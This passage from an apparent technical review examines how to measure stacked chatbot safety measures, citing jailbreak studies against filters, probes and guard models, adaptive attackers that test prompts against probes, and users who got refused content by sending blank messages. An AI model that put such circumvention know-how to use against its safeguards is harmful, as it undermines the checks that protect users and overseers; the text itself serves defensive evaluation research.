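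Their method gives each instruction a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong in the best mix, with 0.5 meaning it makes no difference. Two résumé instructions based on expert opinion scored 0.54 and 0.58 when tested as a pair. When the researchers added an instruction based on hiring data, it scored 0.64 and the other two fell to 0.38 and 0.36. The new instruction largely overlapped with the other two, so the method now rejected both after previously accepting them. An instruction's value therefore depends on what else is in the stack, as with the duplicated filter.

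The scores are uncertain, though. In the test of all seven résumé instructions, the 94 percent interval for the best one ran from 0.25 to 1. The method also compares only the overall proportions of each answer, so an instruction could score well by producing the right number of "high quality" ratings for the wrong résumés. Choosing instructions by these scores raised F1, the standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, from 0.65 to 0.71 for résumés and from 0.62 to 0.66 for reoffending. The 800 résumés for each of the 128 combinations were enough to calculate ordinary additive interactions as well, which would be easier to use when deciding whether to remove an instruction.

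### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed built a larger stack and tested it against an automated attacker that adapted its prompts to each safeguard. They used 100 harmful tasks, three runs of the attack, and two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b. The main results are for Vicuna, which is easier to attack:

| Safeguard | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
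|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text the model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual surface patterns | 74% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the model's internal activity | 73% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same at an earlier stage | 75% | 15% |
| Refusal prompt | Tells the model to refuse harmful requests | 75% | 39% |
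| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and answers with a separate model | 3% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | | 2% | 83% |

The guard model provided almost all of the protection, and five of the other six safeguards had no detectable effect on the attack. The attacks on protected models started from prompts that had already worked on the bare model, so the small rises to 75 percent do not mean that a safeguard helped the attacker.

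Two safeguards can fail on the same tasks because they share a weakness or because those tasks are easy to attack. To distinguish these explanations, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguards as a control. The average correlation between attack successes in two control runs was 0.62. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was 0.026 above the control average, and the three estimates of the control correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. No pair's correlation was distinguishable from the control.

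Task difficulty explained most of the association. After adjusting for how often each task succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation among these 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71 percent. On Llama-2, where attacks rarely succeeded, the drop was 34 percent. The earlier example with plain and disguised requests had the same pattern. A raw correlation is therefore poor evidence that the safeguards share a design flaw, though the study does not show that they are independent.

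Alotaibi and Ahmed also scored every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts, as the formula for joint misses requires. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the model's own answers. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but made very little difference, because nearly all of those attacks would have failed anyway. Judged only by the number of prompts it blocked, the probe would have looked like one of the best safeguards in the stack.

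Stacked safeguards can perform worse than tests of the individual layers suggest. From those tests, a company might predict that a task will get through the stack only if it got past each layer in its separate test. For the six safeguards without the guard model, this predicts that 47 percent of attacks will succeed, but 57 percent did. On Llama-2, the predicted rate was 1.3 percent and the actual rate was 6.3 percent. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger member alone.

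They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but much of it may come from randomness in the attack. An attack counts as getting past every layer on a task only if it succeeds in six separate runs, and any run can fail by chance. With a success rate of 74 percent and a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs against no safeguard would both succeed on about 67 percent of tasks. For three of the four pairs, the predictions were 65 to 67 percent and the actual results were 72 to 76 percent. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore have produced about the same gap, between a predicted 67 percent and an actual 74 percent.

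The evidence of an interaction is stronger for false refusals, because nobody was searching for prompts that worked. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards tested alone. The assembled stack refused those 60 and 23 more. The refusal prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change what the model receives, and together they produced refusals that neither caused separately. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

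The AI model that graded the attacks refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, most often where the attack had worked. A second grader judged 167 of the 240 to be successful attacks. Counting the ungraded answers as harmless would have lowered the measured attack success rates by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. The guard model had no missing grades under the main attack because it let so little through. In a deployment log, the same error would make weak safeguards look better than they are. One of the paper's two authors also checked 618 of the most doubtful answers and found more successful attacks than the graders had, but using those labels did not change the finding about pairs.

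Alotaibi and Ahmed then used another kind of attack, with about a thirtieth as many attempts per task. It succeeded less often than the earlier attack against every safeguard except the guard model, where its success rate was 19 percent, compared with 3 percent for the earlier attack. The removal effect of the guard model therefore depends on the attacker, and real traffic contains a changing mixture of attackers.

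*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) picks the best defences at each of several stages and tests only combinations of those. This makes a large search manageable, but it can discard a safeguard that is weak alone yet helps against the few attacks the others miss.

### External classifiers and internal probes

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a much larger effect from adding filters to a trained model. In a test of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, 86 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, and 4.4 percent succeeded with classifiers on its inputs and outputs. The 81.6 percentage-point difference is the removal effect of the two classifiers as a pair. The comparison covers only two combinations, so it cannot separate the effect of the input classifier from that of the output classifier or show how either interacts with refusal training.

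Refusal training probably stops more than 14 percent of harmful requests in general, because the test prompts included many of the attacks that work best on current models, which training was likely to miss. A success rate per prompt is also a poor measure of whether someone who can keep trying will succeed. In a public challenge, 339 participants who passed at least one question made more than 300,000 attempts against a version of the system. None of them got answers to all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four eventually did.

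*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of classifier complement each other. It compared two external classifiers, which read the conversation as text, with a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity. On about 7,000 conversations from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe's scores were less correlated with those of the larger external classifier than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two external classifiers, and used less compute.

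All three classifiers scored the same conversations, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain why one pair was more correlated than the other. This comparison is therefore better evidence that the safeguards complement each other than a single correlation would be. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same data they used to test it, which biases the results upward, although equal weights worked almost as well for the best pair.

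Cunningham and colleagues' probe may have performed well because its test was very different from that of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes, which blocked no successful attack prompts on Vicuna. It used every layer of a modern model, and the conversations were a fixed set that nobody had tailored to beat it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker checked each prompt against the probe while searching. For a log-based study, this means that safeguards that complement each other on last month's attacks may stop doing so once attackers adapt.

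Cunningham and colleagues also tested a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, to catch harms that separate filters on each can miss. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts against the separate filters and 2 in about 226,000 against the combined classifier. The rate for the combined classifier was less than half as high, but with so few discoveries the difference could be due to chance.

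### From test prompts to real traffic

Hu and colleagues provide a rare direct check on how well laboratory effects carry over. They replayed 150,454 real inputs from two days of use, once with both filters and once with only the response filter. Removing the input filter raised the share of displayed answers that an automatic grader called harmful from 0.0785 to 0.0798 percent. That works out at about 118 and 120 harmful answers:

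| Removing the input filter | Test prompts | Real inputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful answers before | 12 | 118 |
| Harmful answers after | 30 | 120 |
| Increase per 100,000 conversations | 1,440 | about 1.3 |

The absolute effect was about a thousand times smaller in real use, mainly because the test prompts were much more likely to lead to harm. The proportional effect was also smaller, with the number of harmful answers rising by 150 percent in the tests and under 2 percent in real use. Labeling errors may explain part of this second difference. Privacy rules prevented people from checking the grader's labels, and if most of the 118 answers were wrongly flagged, they would hide a larger proportional change.

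The effect of guardrails depends on the model as well as the prompts. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same guardrails with different models in a simulated control room run by AI agents. They lowered the failure rate by 6.9 points with one model and raised it by 2.1 points with another.

A company can still use laboratory results if it breaks them down by type of request. In the earlier example with 50 plain and 50 disguised harmful requests, the interaction between the filter and refusal training is +45 among the plain requests and +5 among the disguised ones. A test set of 10 plain and 90 disguised requests would give a total interaction of +18, but weighting the two types by their shares in real traffic would recover the correct +50. To do this, the company must estimate those shares and assume that the safeguards affect each type of request the same way in the laboratory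 as in use.

Laboratory tests can also help estimate the harms under a combination that the rollout never produced, such as training alone in the earlier example, where the company launched the filter first. If the ratio interaction in laboratory tests of the same two measures is between 1.2 and 2, training alone would leave between 25 and 42 harms, and the additive interaction would be between about +38 and +55. These ranges assume that the laboratory ratio holds in real traffic. The replay gives reason to doubt that, but using the ranges is still better than silently assuming that the interaction is zero.

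A filter that can only block answers cannot create harmful ones on a fixed set of prompts. If an AIPW estimate from the logs shows that such a filter raises the harm rate, the likely explanations are confounding, changes in the judge's errors, or users reacting to being blocked. A laboratory test on prompts drawn from the same log would rule out user reactions and help the company look for the other two.

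The most useful check may be to turn a laboratory experiment into an artificial log. The company would run a large sample of real prompts under all four combinations and label every result, which would give it the true interaction for that sample. It would then keep one result per prompt, choosing the strict combinations more often for prompts that looked risky, and run double machine learning on the remaining data. If the procedure failed to recover the known interaction, there would be a problem with the company's models, overlap or sample size. Repeating the exercise without the risk score would show how much bias a hidden confounder of that strength causes. The sample would have to be far larger than those in the laboratory studies described here, since even Hu and colleagues' harm-heavy test produced only 46 harmful answers with both filters off.

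## Randomised trials and natural experiments on live platforms

Laboratory tests on fixed prompts leave out the people who write the prompts. Live platforms have real users, and some run randomised trials, so researchers can compare an estimate from logs with the result of a trial of the same treatment. A very large comparison of this kind in advertising was discouraging for double machine learning.

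### Double machine learning on 663 advertising experiments

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The data contain about 7.9 billion records, each covering one user in one experiment. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included about 7.3 million users.

In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided the advertiser's target audience into a test group, who could see the advertisement, and a control group, who could not. When the advertisement won the auction for a space on a control user's page, Facebook showed the runner-up instead. The control group therefore shows what people would have done without the campaign.

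For the log-based estimate, the researchers used only the test group, which gave them the same kind of data an advertiser would have from an ordinary campaign. In the median experiment, 77 percent of the test group saw the advertisement at least once. The researchers compared exposed users with unexposed ones and adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, activity on Facebook, recent purchases, and Facebook's prediction of whether the user would do what the advertiser wanted. They used an orthogonal score, three-fold cross-fitting, and deep neural networks for both nuisance functions. They also tried matching, an older method that compares exposed and unexposed users with similar propensities for exposure.

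They measured lift, the percentage by which advertisements raise the share of exposed users who take some action. If 1.0 percent would have bought the product anyway and 1.2 percent did, the lift is 20 percent. The median lifts were:

| Stage of purchase | Typical action | Trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle | Adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
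| Late | Buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Individual errors were larger than these medians suggest, because some estimates were too high and others too low. Double machine learning had a median error of 115, 103 and 57 percentage points at the three stages. It came closer to the trial result than the raw comparison did in roughly four-fifths of cases, and it removed at least half of the bias in more than half of them. It made the estimate worse in the remaining fifth.

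### Missing data or an unstable model

Gordon and colleagues believe the main problem is the data. Facebook's auctions depend on the bids, the quality of each advertisement, and a continually updated prediction of the user's behaviour. To reconstruct who saw an advertisement, an analyst would need to know whether it entered each auction, whether it won, and whether the user scrolled far enough to see it. Platforms typically do not keep these records, because recording billions of auctions a day would require immense storage. The researchers had most user features only as of the Sunday before a campaign, plus a prediction from the user's first auction. Neither would show that someone started shopping for shoes in the campaign's second week. People also have to visit Facebook to see an advertisement, and those who spend more time online tend to buy more online anyway.

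This explanation is plausible, but the published results suggest that the model also had problems. Among middle-stage outcomes with a true lift of around 38 percent, a quarter of the double machine learning estimates were −96 percent or lower, which would mean the advertisements stopped almost everyone from acting. Three-quarters of the matching estimates for the same outcomes were above +124 percent. Missing data on users' eagerness to buy would push estimates up, so it cannot easily explain the very low ones, but unstable weights from poor overlap could.

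Both methods were more accurate when a smaller share of users saw the advertisement, which left more unexposed users for comparison. They were also more accurate when few people would have bought without seeing it, and when the campaign targeted new customers instead of people who had already dealt with the advertiser. The errors remained large even in these cases.

### From advertisements to safety filters

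Advertising systems show more advertisements to people they predict will buy, and safety classifiers assign stricter settings to users they predict will cause harm. In both cases, the predicted outcome determines the treatment. The resulting bias usually makes advertisements look more effective than they are and safety measures look less effective.

The advertising comparison was harder than the one a safety analyst should make. Each campaign was enabled for the whole test group, but 77 percent saw the advertisement, and the researchers compared users who saw it with users who did not. A company whose filter is on for some accounts and off for others can compare those two groups of accounts instead, regardless of whether the filter fired.

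A company's own decisions also involve no rival bidders, and the company can save their exact inputs. The advertising results are therefore strong evidence against relying on thousands of general user features, but weaker evidence against adjusting for a complete record of the decision.

### Where adjustment came closer

Advertising may be an unusually difficult field for observational studies. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, contrasts it with medicine, where two reviews found that observational studies and randomised trials gave broadly similar results.

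Adjustment has also worked well on Facebook itself. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied whether people are more likely to share a link after seeing a friend share it. Facebook had randomly hidden some of these posts. Users shared a link 0.130 percent of the time after seeing a friend's post and 0.019 percent of the time when Facebook had hidden it, so exposure made sharing 6.8 times as likely. The researchers then replaced the randomised control group with 677 million records from ordinary use and adjusted for different sets of features:

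| Features used for adjustment | Estimated ratio |
|---|---:|
| None | 28.5 |
| Demographics and general activity | 20.0 |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 |
| Demographics and general activity, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.8 |
| All of these | 7.4 |
| Randomised trial | 6.8 |

Adjusting for past sharing from the same website helped more than adjusting for past sharing from thousands of others. Adjusting for all the features left an error small enough to be due to chance. In a safety log, the closest equivalent would be a count of the account's earlier attempts at the same kind of harm. But adjustment worked poorly for websites that few people had shared before, and new accounts and new types of attack also lack history. Even relevant history was not enough for Gordon and colleagues, who had up to a month of users' past purchases and similar actions.

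The error also depends on whether the effect is expressed as a ratio or a difference. Without adjustment, the estimated ratio was four times too high, but the estimated difference was 0.126 percentage points instead of 0.111, only 13 percent too high. Exposure caused most of the sharing among exposed users, so the difference could not be overstated by much. It could be overstated by a much larger percentage for a safety measure that prevents only a small share of harms.

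Eckles and Bakshy adjusted using propensity scores alone. They expected little benefit from also modelling the outcome because shares were rare. Fewer than 0.2 percent of records ended in one, and harm is often even rarer.

In 1986 Robert LaLonde took a randomised trial of a job training programme, replaced its control group with people from national surveys, and found that the adjustment methods of the time often failed to reproduce the trial's result. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) repeated the exercise on the same programme with modern estimators, including AIPW and double machine learning.

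In the most widely used version of the data, the trial estimate was that training raised yearly earnings by $1,794. An unadjusted comparison of trainees with people in one survey gave −$8,497, because the people in the survey were much better off to begin with. Every adjusted estimate using that survey was positive, and the AIPW estimate was close to the trial estimate. With a second survey, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After the researchers removed people who had no good counterparts in that survey, the trial estimate was $306 and all the adjusted estimates were negative, though too imprecise to rule out chance. With LaLonde's original sample of men, most estimates were negative, although the trial estimate was a gain of $886.

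Imbens and Xu ran a negative control that showed signs of these failures. They estimated the "effect" of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began, and every method gave a large negative estimate with both surveys. The good match in the first survey may therefore be partly luck. Estimates for particular types of people were also much less reliable than the average. They ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data. An additive interaction is a difference between effects, so an accurate average effect is only weak evidence that the interaction estimate is right.

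In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6 percent of one sample of computers. In a similar sample, 4.5 percent of computers had the feature because their users had chosen it. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) compares the two samples. Careful adjustment of the data from the second sample reproduced the trial's result for a general measure of performance. The outcome the feature targeted fell by 43 percent in the trial, but by 54 percent in the best adjusted estimates.

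Tuning the machine-learning models to the data made a large difference. Without it, doubly robust estimates could be as biased as the raw comparison. Gordon and colleagues had tuned their models on a random subset of cases and reused those settings for the rest, which may have contributed to their errors.

The usual sensitivity analysis also failed to flag the overestimate, since no plausible confounder could have reduced such a strong effect to zero. Young and Dillon recommend testing instead whether a confounder could push the effect below the value that matters for the decision, such as the treatment's cost. They found a better warning sign in the recorded features, which explained almost none of the variation in the targeted outcome. But features normally explain this little when harm is rare, so the warning would apply to nearly every safety log.

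### Trials of content filters on Nextdoor

Trials of safety measures themselves are less common. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Each trial had 100,000 members, and half of them had a filter for content that was offensive but did not clearly break the rules.

The first trial, in 2022, tested a filter on comments in the United States. It hid a comment only if a member had reported it and a model predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. The filter cut views of offensive comments by 12 percent, probably because many people had read them before anyone reported them. The second trial began in November 2023 and covered four countries. Nextdoor scored English-language posts and comments almost immediately with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google,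 and hid those with high scores from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent and views of offensive comments by about 70 percent.

Neither filter detectably changed how often members visited, how much they read or wrote, or how many offensive posts and comments they created. The only exception among 24 such measures was the average toxicity of the comments members saw in the second trial, which fell slightly, almost as a direct result of hiding the worst comments.

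Grüning and Katsaros attribute the lack of behavioural change to Nextdoor not telling authors that it had hidden their posts, which gave them no new reason to write differently. The researchers suggest testing filters that notify the author.

The design is another reason for caution, because Nextdoor randomised only what members saw. Members in the filtered group saw fewer offensive posts, but everyone outside that group could still see what they wrote. The trials therefore tested whether people write fewer offensive posts after reading fewer of them. They could not show how authors would react if the filter hid their posts from all readers.

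The published averages and standard deviations imply that the trials could reliably detect a change of a few percent in visits, but only a change of about 50 percent or more in offensive comments written, because so few members wrote any. The trials therefore provide strong evidence that filtering does not drive users away, but weak evidence that it does not affect offensive writing.

### Score thresholds on Facebook

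A chatbot user usually notices a block, so a study of moderation that commenters could see is more relevant. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) used a natural experiment, where a platform's ordinary rules create nearly random variation. Facebook scores comments for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, it hides the comment from readers who keep the default view. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the commenter. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so the researchers applied regression discontinuity to 412 million comments by 1.3 million American users in summer 2022.

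The score did not fully determine whether a comment was deleted, because user reports could lead to the removal of a comment below the threshold and other systems could prevent the removal of one above it. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the probability of deletion. If later violations fell by 0.06 per user at the threshold and the probability of deletion rose by 50 percentage points, deletion would prevent 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 violations per user.

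Deletion reduced violations by first-time offenders by an estimated 0.12 in the following week, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.15. Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations, so deletion prevented about half. It also led first-time offenders to post 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13. After four weeks, the reduction in violations was 0.19 and still significant, but the reduction in posting was no longer detectable.

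In discussions with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion prevented about 0.9 later violations, compared with an average of 1.5 just below the threshold. The estimate was almost the same when the researchers counted only other participants' comments, so deletion affected other people too. Deletion had no significant effect in longer discussions, and hiding comments had none in any setting.

The study counts a violation whenever Facebook hid or deleted a later comment. If users learned to word threats in ways that Facebook's systems missed, the count would fall even if the threats continued. A judge that misses the same violations as the filter has the same weakness.

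The two thresholds form a small stack, but we cannot use them to estimate the interaction between hiding and deletion. Facebook was already hiding comments just below the deletion threshold, so the deletion estimate measures the effect of deleting a comment rather than hiding it. The estimate for hiding alone comes from comments with lower scores, so adding the two would not give their joint effect on any one kind of comment. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that the effect of deletion compared with no action could be larger than their estimate.

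Deletion also came with a warning, which Grüning and Katsaros think explains why deletion changed behaviour and hiding did not. They may be right, but the Facebook study estimates the combined effect of deletion and the warning, so it cannot separate their effects.

### Calibrating a log with a small trial

A trial captures users' reactions to a measure as well as its direct effect. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that leaving some users unmoderated exposes others to harm, and that malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation. A company may therefore agree to only a small holdout, which will usually give imprecise estimates of the effect on rare harms.

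The safest way to improve a trial's precision is to use the rest of the log only for prediction. The company trains a harm predictor on conversations outside the trial and subtracts its predictions from the outcomes inside the trial, which adds no bias to a randomised comparison. *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests* (Sales, 2023) applied this idea to more than 250 randomised comparisons on an educational platform. The gain was equivalent to adding about 20 percent more participants on average, and 50 to 80 percent more in some cases. It would probably be smaller for rare harms, which are hard to predict.

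Combining the trial with a separate effect estimate from the log could improve precision more, but it requires information about the log's bias. Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, work out when this helps. For one trial and one log estimate, their formula becomes

combined estimate = [T/s² + (L − μ)/(v² + γ²)] / [1/s² + 1/(v² + γ²)],

where T and L are the trial and log estimates, s and v are their standard errors, and μ and γ are the mean and standard deviation of the bias in similar log studies.

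If the company knows nothing about the bias, γ is effectively infinite and the log gets no weight. Setting μ to the gap between the log and the trial is circular. The corrected log estimate then equals the trial estimate, so combining them adds no information, yet the formula still gives a smaller standard error. Wu and colleagues prove that this false confidence also arises with many log studies when the analyst estimates the bias from the same data.

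They learn μ and γ from calibration studies, which apply the same log-based method to treatments whose true effect is known to be zero. A safety company could create such studies by running a filter in shadow mode, before launch, on the accounts that its assignment rule selects. Any effect that double machine learning then finds is bias.

Take the filter with a true removal effect of 10 harms per 100,000 conversations. Suppose a small holdout estimates that the filter prevents 14, with a standard error of 5, and the log gives 4, with a standard error of 1. Calibration studies suggest that the log understates such effects by 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3:

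| Method | Harms prevented per 100,000 | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Holdout alone | 14.0 | 5.0 |
| Holdout and log, assuming no bias | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Holdout and calibrated log | 11.9 | 2.7 |

The calibrated combination is about as precise as a holdout 3.5 times as large. That figure slightly overstates the gain, because the company would have to estimate the 7 and the 3 from a limited number of studies.

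Holdouts on some safety measures could also help calibrate the log estimates for others. Gordon and colleagues suggest a similar approach for advertising, in which trials on a subset of campaigns are used to build a model that predicts the results for the rest. A chatbot company may have only a dozen safety measures to learn from, whereas Facebook has hundreds of campaigns.

Both approaches assume that the bias is similar in the calibration studies and in the estimate they correct. Shadow deployments cannot reveal bias from users' reactions to being blocked. The bias also changes when the company revises its assignment rule or attackers change their methods, so a company that relies on calibration would need to repeat it regularly.

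## Studies of deployed chatbots from logs and company reports

No published study appears to have used deployment logs to estimate the effects of several safety measures and how they interact. Researchers have used double machine learning for related questions. For example, *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to estimate how the wording of prompts affects task performance, rather than harm. The closest work to a safety-stack analysis is Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, which estimates how a refusal affects whether the user continues the conversation.

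### Refusals as a natural experiment

Kireyev analysed 15 models in two public collections of chats. WildChat comes from a site that gave people free access to OpenAI's models, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where visitors chose among many models. The treatment is a refusal of the user's first message, and the outcome is whether the user then sends another message. Kireyev kept only chats whose first message had a noticeable risk score from OpenAI's moderation classifier, because refusals are concentrated in those chats.

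Kireyev uses the randomness in how language models write to compare refused and answered chats. A plain comparison would be badly confounded, because models mostly refuse risky prompts and the people who send those prompts behave differently from other users. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a borderline prompt has a 60 percent chance of a reply that starts with "Sorry" and a 40 percent chance of one that starts with "Sure", about six in ten people who send it get a refusal, selected by chance. Comparing them with the people who get an answer is like running a small randomised trial.

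Ten chats in the WildChat logs begin with an identical prompt requesting that GPT-4 Turbo write an episode of a children's series in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once.

Exact duplicates are too rare to give precise estimates, so Kireyev also compared similar prompts, using AIPW with five-fold cross-fitting. Kireyev adjusted for the risk score and an embedding of the first message. The estimates describe the effect on the chats that the model refused, not on all chats.

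The hypnosis prompt shows how a single chat enters the calculation. In one of the nine refused chats, the user left. The outcome model had predicted a 29.3 percent chance that this user would continue after an answer, and GPT-4 Turbo refused 16.3 percent of all chats in this log, so the chat contributes (0 − 0.293)/0.163 = −1.80. In the answered chat, the user also left, despite a predicted 37.1 percent chance of continuing. That chat contributes +2.24, which corrects for the outcome model overpredicting how often such users continue. The average contribution over all 36,410 chats is −0.134, a drop of 13.4 percentage points in the chance of continuing.

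The propensity model also underestimated the chance of refusal in this example, putting it at only 50 to 56 percent although GPT-4 Turbo had refused the prompt nine times out of ten. Most chats have no exact duplicates to check such estimates against.

### What happened after a refusal

Kireyev calls each pairing of a model with a pool of traffic a cell. Thirteen of the 19 cells had enough data for a precise estimate:

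| Model | Traffic | Change in share of users who continued (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
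| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

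Seven of the estimates are significant losses, from 2.9 to 17.4 points. The loss seems to shrink across the three GPT-4 versions, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a trend.

Adjustment made a large difference for some models. Without it, the estimated drop from Koala-13b's refusals was 21 points instead of 3. Most of the raw gap arose because people who sent the prompts that Koala refused were likely to leave no matter how it replied.

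The one large positive estimate, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably reflects persistent users. An AI judge found that 78 percent of their non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request, the same share as across all 13 cells. But blank messages made up 41 percent of the follow-ups in this cell, compared with at most 5.5 percent in any other. Sending a blank message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write.

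Continued use is therefore not necessarily a good outcome for a safety team, which may count a user's departure as a success. The published counts imply that users tried again in the same chat after roughly one refusal in ten, though the true figure is probably higher. In the three largest WildChat cells, 77 to 84 percent of matched pairs of near-identical prompts came from a single IP address, so the same person had often sent the same prompt in more than one chat. This study counts someone who abandons a refused chat and starts a new one as lost. An analysis of safety logs would have to count that person's success in the new chat against the original refusal.

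### Overlap, repeat users and traffic

The strictest models were the hardest to study. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 percent of its risky prompts, and nearly half of those prompts had an estimated refusal probability above 90 percent, leaving too few answered chats to compare with the refused ones. The estimated loss was 24.5 points, with an interval 23 points wide despite 1,608 refusals. It fell to 18.0 points when Kireyev dropped prompts with extreme refusal probabilities. The other five excluded cells had fewer than 500 refusals each. A company is likely to have too few comparison cases for its best-enforced measures as well.

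Repeat users mattered even more. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo cell, grouping chats by IP address made the standard error 6.55 times as large. The interval without grouping was +6.0 to +10.3, which looks conclusive, but grouping widened it to −5.9 to +22.2, which includes zero. Because variance is the square of the standard error, the 29,936 chats in this cell carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. Across the 13 cells, ten estimates would have looked significant without grouping, but only seven were significant with it.

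The effect of a refusal may also vary with the traffic. On the same site and with the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal led to a drop of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with extra risky prompts. Kireyev concludes that the size of the drop depends partly on the users. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If the two samples are independent, the 4.7-point difference has a standard error of about 2.6, so it could be due to chance.

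The logs contain clearer evidence that traffic changes. The refusal rate of one dated version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.4 percent in November 2023 to 25.4 percent in March 2024. Since the version was fixed, the likely cause is a shift towards prompts that the model tends to refuse. Adding the date to the recorded features moved the estimates in the three largest cells by at most 0.13 points, so the text and risk score had apparently captured most of the shift already. Changes in traffic would be harder to adjust for in a safety log, because the date often determines which measures are on.

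### Judge errors and hidden confounders

Kireyev used GPT-5.4 mini to decide which replies were refusals, with an open classifier, WildGuard, as a fallback. The two agreed on 89 percent of replies overall. But in general traffic, WildGuard disagreed with 82 percent of the refusal labels that GPT-5.4 mini gave to GPT-4o-mini's replies, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini often refuses softly and offers something else.

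With WildGuard's labels alone, the three GPT-4 versions still had significant losses of 6.8 to 13.8 points, but the loss for Vicuna-13b fell from 7.1 to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. Kireyev also calculated what share of supposed refusals would have to be mislabelled, in the most damaging way, to erase each of the seven significant losses. The shares ranged from 24 to 51 percent, at least twice the observed disagreement between the judges. These thresholds are somewhat optimistic, because when Kireyev flipped the labels in one cell and repeated the whole analysis, 17.6 percent was enough to erase the loss, instead of 31.5 percent.

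A company studying its own stack would have an advantage because it knows which measures it enabled. Errors by its judge would affect the harm label rather than the record of those measures.

Kireyev tested sensitivity to hidden confounders with Γ (gamma), the factor by which something unrecorded would have to multiply the odds of refusal, within pairs of similar prompts, before a loss stopped being significant. Γ was above 3 in six of the 13 cells, which Kireyev treats as strong. For two of those six, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, the high Γ is not very reassuring, because neither had a significant loss under AIPW. Their Γ values came from pairing prompts by risk score alone, a cruder method that put their losses at 16.0 and 13.1 points, compared with 3.1 and 1.0 under AIPW.

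The highest Γ in the study was 6.3. In the earlier example of a useless strict setting, malicious users' odds of getting that setting were 13.5 times those of other users. A Γ of 3 may be a demanding test when random sampling decides who gets a refusal, but it is a weak test when the company chooses settings based on suspicion.

### From refusals to filters and system prompts

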